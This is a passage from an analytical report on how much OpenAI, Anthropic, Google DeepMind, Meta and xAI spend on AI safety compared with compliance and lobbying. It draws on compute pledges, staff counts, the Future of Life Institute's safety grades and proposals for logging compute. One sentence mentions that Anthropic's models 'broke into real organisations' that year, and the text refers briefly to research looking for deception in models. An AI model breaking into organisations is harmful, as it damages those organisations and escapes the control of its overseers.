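After senators asked about the pledge that summer, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This commitment may be easier to meet than the original, though it sounds more generous, because work that product teams already do could count. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would let outsiders check whether it has met either commitment.

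OpenAI made the pledge seven weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, when a reputation for care was especially useful to the company. The pledge required little of OpenAI until the researchers asked for chips. It may have been insincere, or it may have been sincere but become inconvenient after demand for ChatGPT used up the chips.

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's board, announced that it would initially commit $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. It did not say how it would divide the money, so this commitment is also hard to check. The foundation's gifts are separate from OpenAI's own budget, so they could grow while the company's safety teams shrank.

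### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish

Google DeepMind publishes a safety framework and much safety research. In 2024, its team for the safety of very advanced AI wrote that it had grown by 39 percent the previous year and by 37 percent so far that year, which means the team had almost doubled. However, growth rates are of little use for comparing companies without the sizes of their teams.

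Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in January 2024 that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security at Meta, and that the company had invested more than $20 billion in this work since 2016. Much of that work deals with harmful posts, scams and fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram, so comparing these figures directly with Anthropic's 6 percent would exaggerate how much Meta devotes to AI safety.

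The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and grades developers twice a year. xAI did not answer its latest survey, so the institute could have missed a small or secretive team. However, the survey was an easy opportunity for xAI to disclose a large safety budget if it had one.

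### Counting people and papers

Former employees sometimes disclose staffing figures that a company does not publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of very advanced AI, and that only about 16 remained. His count depended on whom he considered a safety researcher, and OpenAI could have moved the same work to other teams. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, but this figure is less useful here because it combines companies with universities and nonprofits.

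Anthropic has since disclosed that dozens of engineers moved from making its models more capable to working on compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). If "dozens" means about 50, the total is about 150, or nearly 3 percent of the workforce.

Mynavi News reports that the first group came mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running models for users). These are some of a developer's most valuable staff, so moving them is better evidence of commitment than publishing another framework. However, compliance is one of the receiving teams, so an engineer who used to make models more capable might now be preparing documents for California.

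Safety publications are easier to count than safety staff, but estimates of their share of AI research vary widely. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that safety made up about 2 percent of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues looked only at generative AI papers from five large companies and six universities, and classified 1,178 of 9,439 (about 12 percent) as being about safety and reliability. The two figures do not show that the share grew, because they cover different groups of papers and define safety differently.

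The share of a company's papers that are about safety can also rise because the company has become more secretive. If a developer publishes 100 papers and 10 are about safety, the share is 10 percent. If it then withholds 60 of the capability papers to keep them from competitors, the share rises to 25 percent. Developers are often most willing to publish their safety papers, so a dominant company that withholds much of its other research could look especially careful by this measure.

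### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is based on companies' conduct rather than their inputs. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They relied on public material and survey answers, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. Each company's final score is an average of the experts' grades, which were not published individually.

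| Developer | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer score (A = 4) | Preparation for existential risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |

The three highest-scoring companies are all leading developers, which fits the idea that market power gives companies the money for safety work. But among the companies whose finances can be compared, Meta had by far the largest profits, and it scored half as much as Anthropic, which was still losing money. The leaders might also score higher because governments and journalists watch them more closely. Five companies are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

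The index also counts some political activity as safety, which makes it a less reliable measure of safety spending. Three of its indicators cover a company's engagement with AI safety regulation, whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised in October 2025, and whether it answered the institute's survey. Anthropic may gain points for supporting stricter rules, even if those rules would also help its business.

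The experts also reviewed evidence only up to 3 June, so they could not take into account the suspension of Fable, the attack on Hugging Face or the training pauses that followed. The grades are still useful for spotting where a company does very little, such as xAI's F for governance, but they cannot be used to work out how much a company spends on safety.

### Safety, compliance and influence at Anthropic

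Anthropic is the only leading developer for which the available figures allow even a rough comparison of the three kinds of spending. The table covers the first half of 2026.

| Kind of spending | Amount | What the amount leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | $23.5 million in lobbying and gifts to an advocacy group | Policy staff not counted as lobbying, and executives' own donations |
| Compliance | No published figure | Everything |
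| Safety | At most $537 million for research computing, if the July share applied | Staff, filters for customers, and mixed work counted as capability |

If the July share was typical, Anthropic spent more on computing for safety research than on influence, as long as research took more than about 4.4 percent of its computing costs. A smaller share would be strange for a company that trains frontier models. Adding salaries would widen the gap between safety and influence spending.

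Even so, the gap is poor evidence against capture, because a company could win a favourable rule for a few million dollars while spending hundreds of millions on safety. A fall in safety spending after a company won a rule that protected it would be more revealing.

The missing compliance figure makes the comparison even harder. Thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that the company will prepare one document for the law and another for real use. That may be unfair, since a company's lawyers could have good reasons to promise a state only what the law requires. Separate documents also don't create separate budgets, because the same test can supply evidence for both.

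For OpenAI, even this comparison is impossible. Its lobbying reports are public, but neither its safety spending nor its safety share is.

### Why one week cannot show a trend

Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, about a quarter of what it spent a year later. If safety had taken 20 percent of the earlier amount and 6 percent of the later one, a critic could correctly say that safety's share had fallen by more than two thirds, and the company could correctly say that safety spending had risen from $466 million to $537 million.

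Anthropic's finances changed quickly in the same period. It had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent by the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi. If profits pay for safety, the share it spends on safety should rise from here. But its models broke into real organisations that year, states adopted new laws, and the company acquired public shareholders, so a rise would have several possible causes.

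Comparing a protected developer with an unprotected one would help show whether protection increases safety spending. Suppose a new licence protects one developer, and the share of its spending that goes to safety then grows from 6 to 8 percent. If an unprotected competitor's share grew from 5 to 8 percent in the same year, the licence may not have caused the first developer's increase. Even this comparison would be unreliable, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and they copy one another and react to the same accidents.

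These are the figures that would make such comparisons possible:

| Data, published regularly | What it would help to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power by purpose, with an unchanged method | Whether the safety share rises or falls | Developers can relabel work |
| Research's share of computing costs | How much money the safety share represents | Competitors would like to know it too |
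| Safety staff and their pay, apart from compliance | Work that needs people more than chips | Many people do both |
| Profit margins, market shares and the lead over the next-best model | Changes in market power | Leads are hard to measure |
| Dates of new rules and the changes each company requested | When protection grew, and who wanted it | Lobbying reports do not give positions |
| Faults that evaluators found, and the time taken to fix them | Whether the spending made anything safer | Developers can redact reports |

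*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how developers could produce the computing figures. A company would log each computing job with the chip hours it used and details such as its purpose and user, separate capability work from other work, and publish the totals. In one example, capability research normally takes 66 percent of a company's computing and 20 percent during a slowdown. Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat the basic version, but that better auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. That might be accurate enough to verify a slowdown, but if they mean 6 percentage points, the error would be as large as the entire safety share Anthropic reported.

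Rules for classifying work can also hide safety effort. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer to count doubtful work as capability, and they treat work that uses little computing power as negligible. These rules suit their purpose of keeping companies from disguising capability research during a slowdown. A measure of safety effort that used the same rules would leave out the ten researchers in the earlier example who spent a month looking for deception with hardly any chips.

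Anthropic's embedded evaluators could fill some of these gaps, since the company plans to have them monitor its published measurements. As a listed company, Anthropic must also publish regular accounts, but ordinary accounting rules do not require it to report safety spending separately. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for federal legislation. According to Mynavi News, these include compulsory risk assessments, audits and access for evaluators, but not a duty for developers to publish what they spend on safety.
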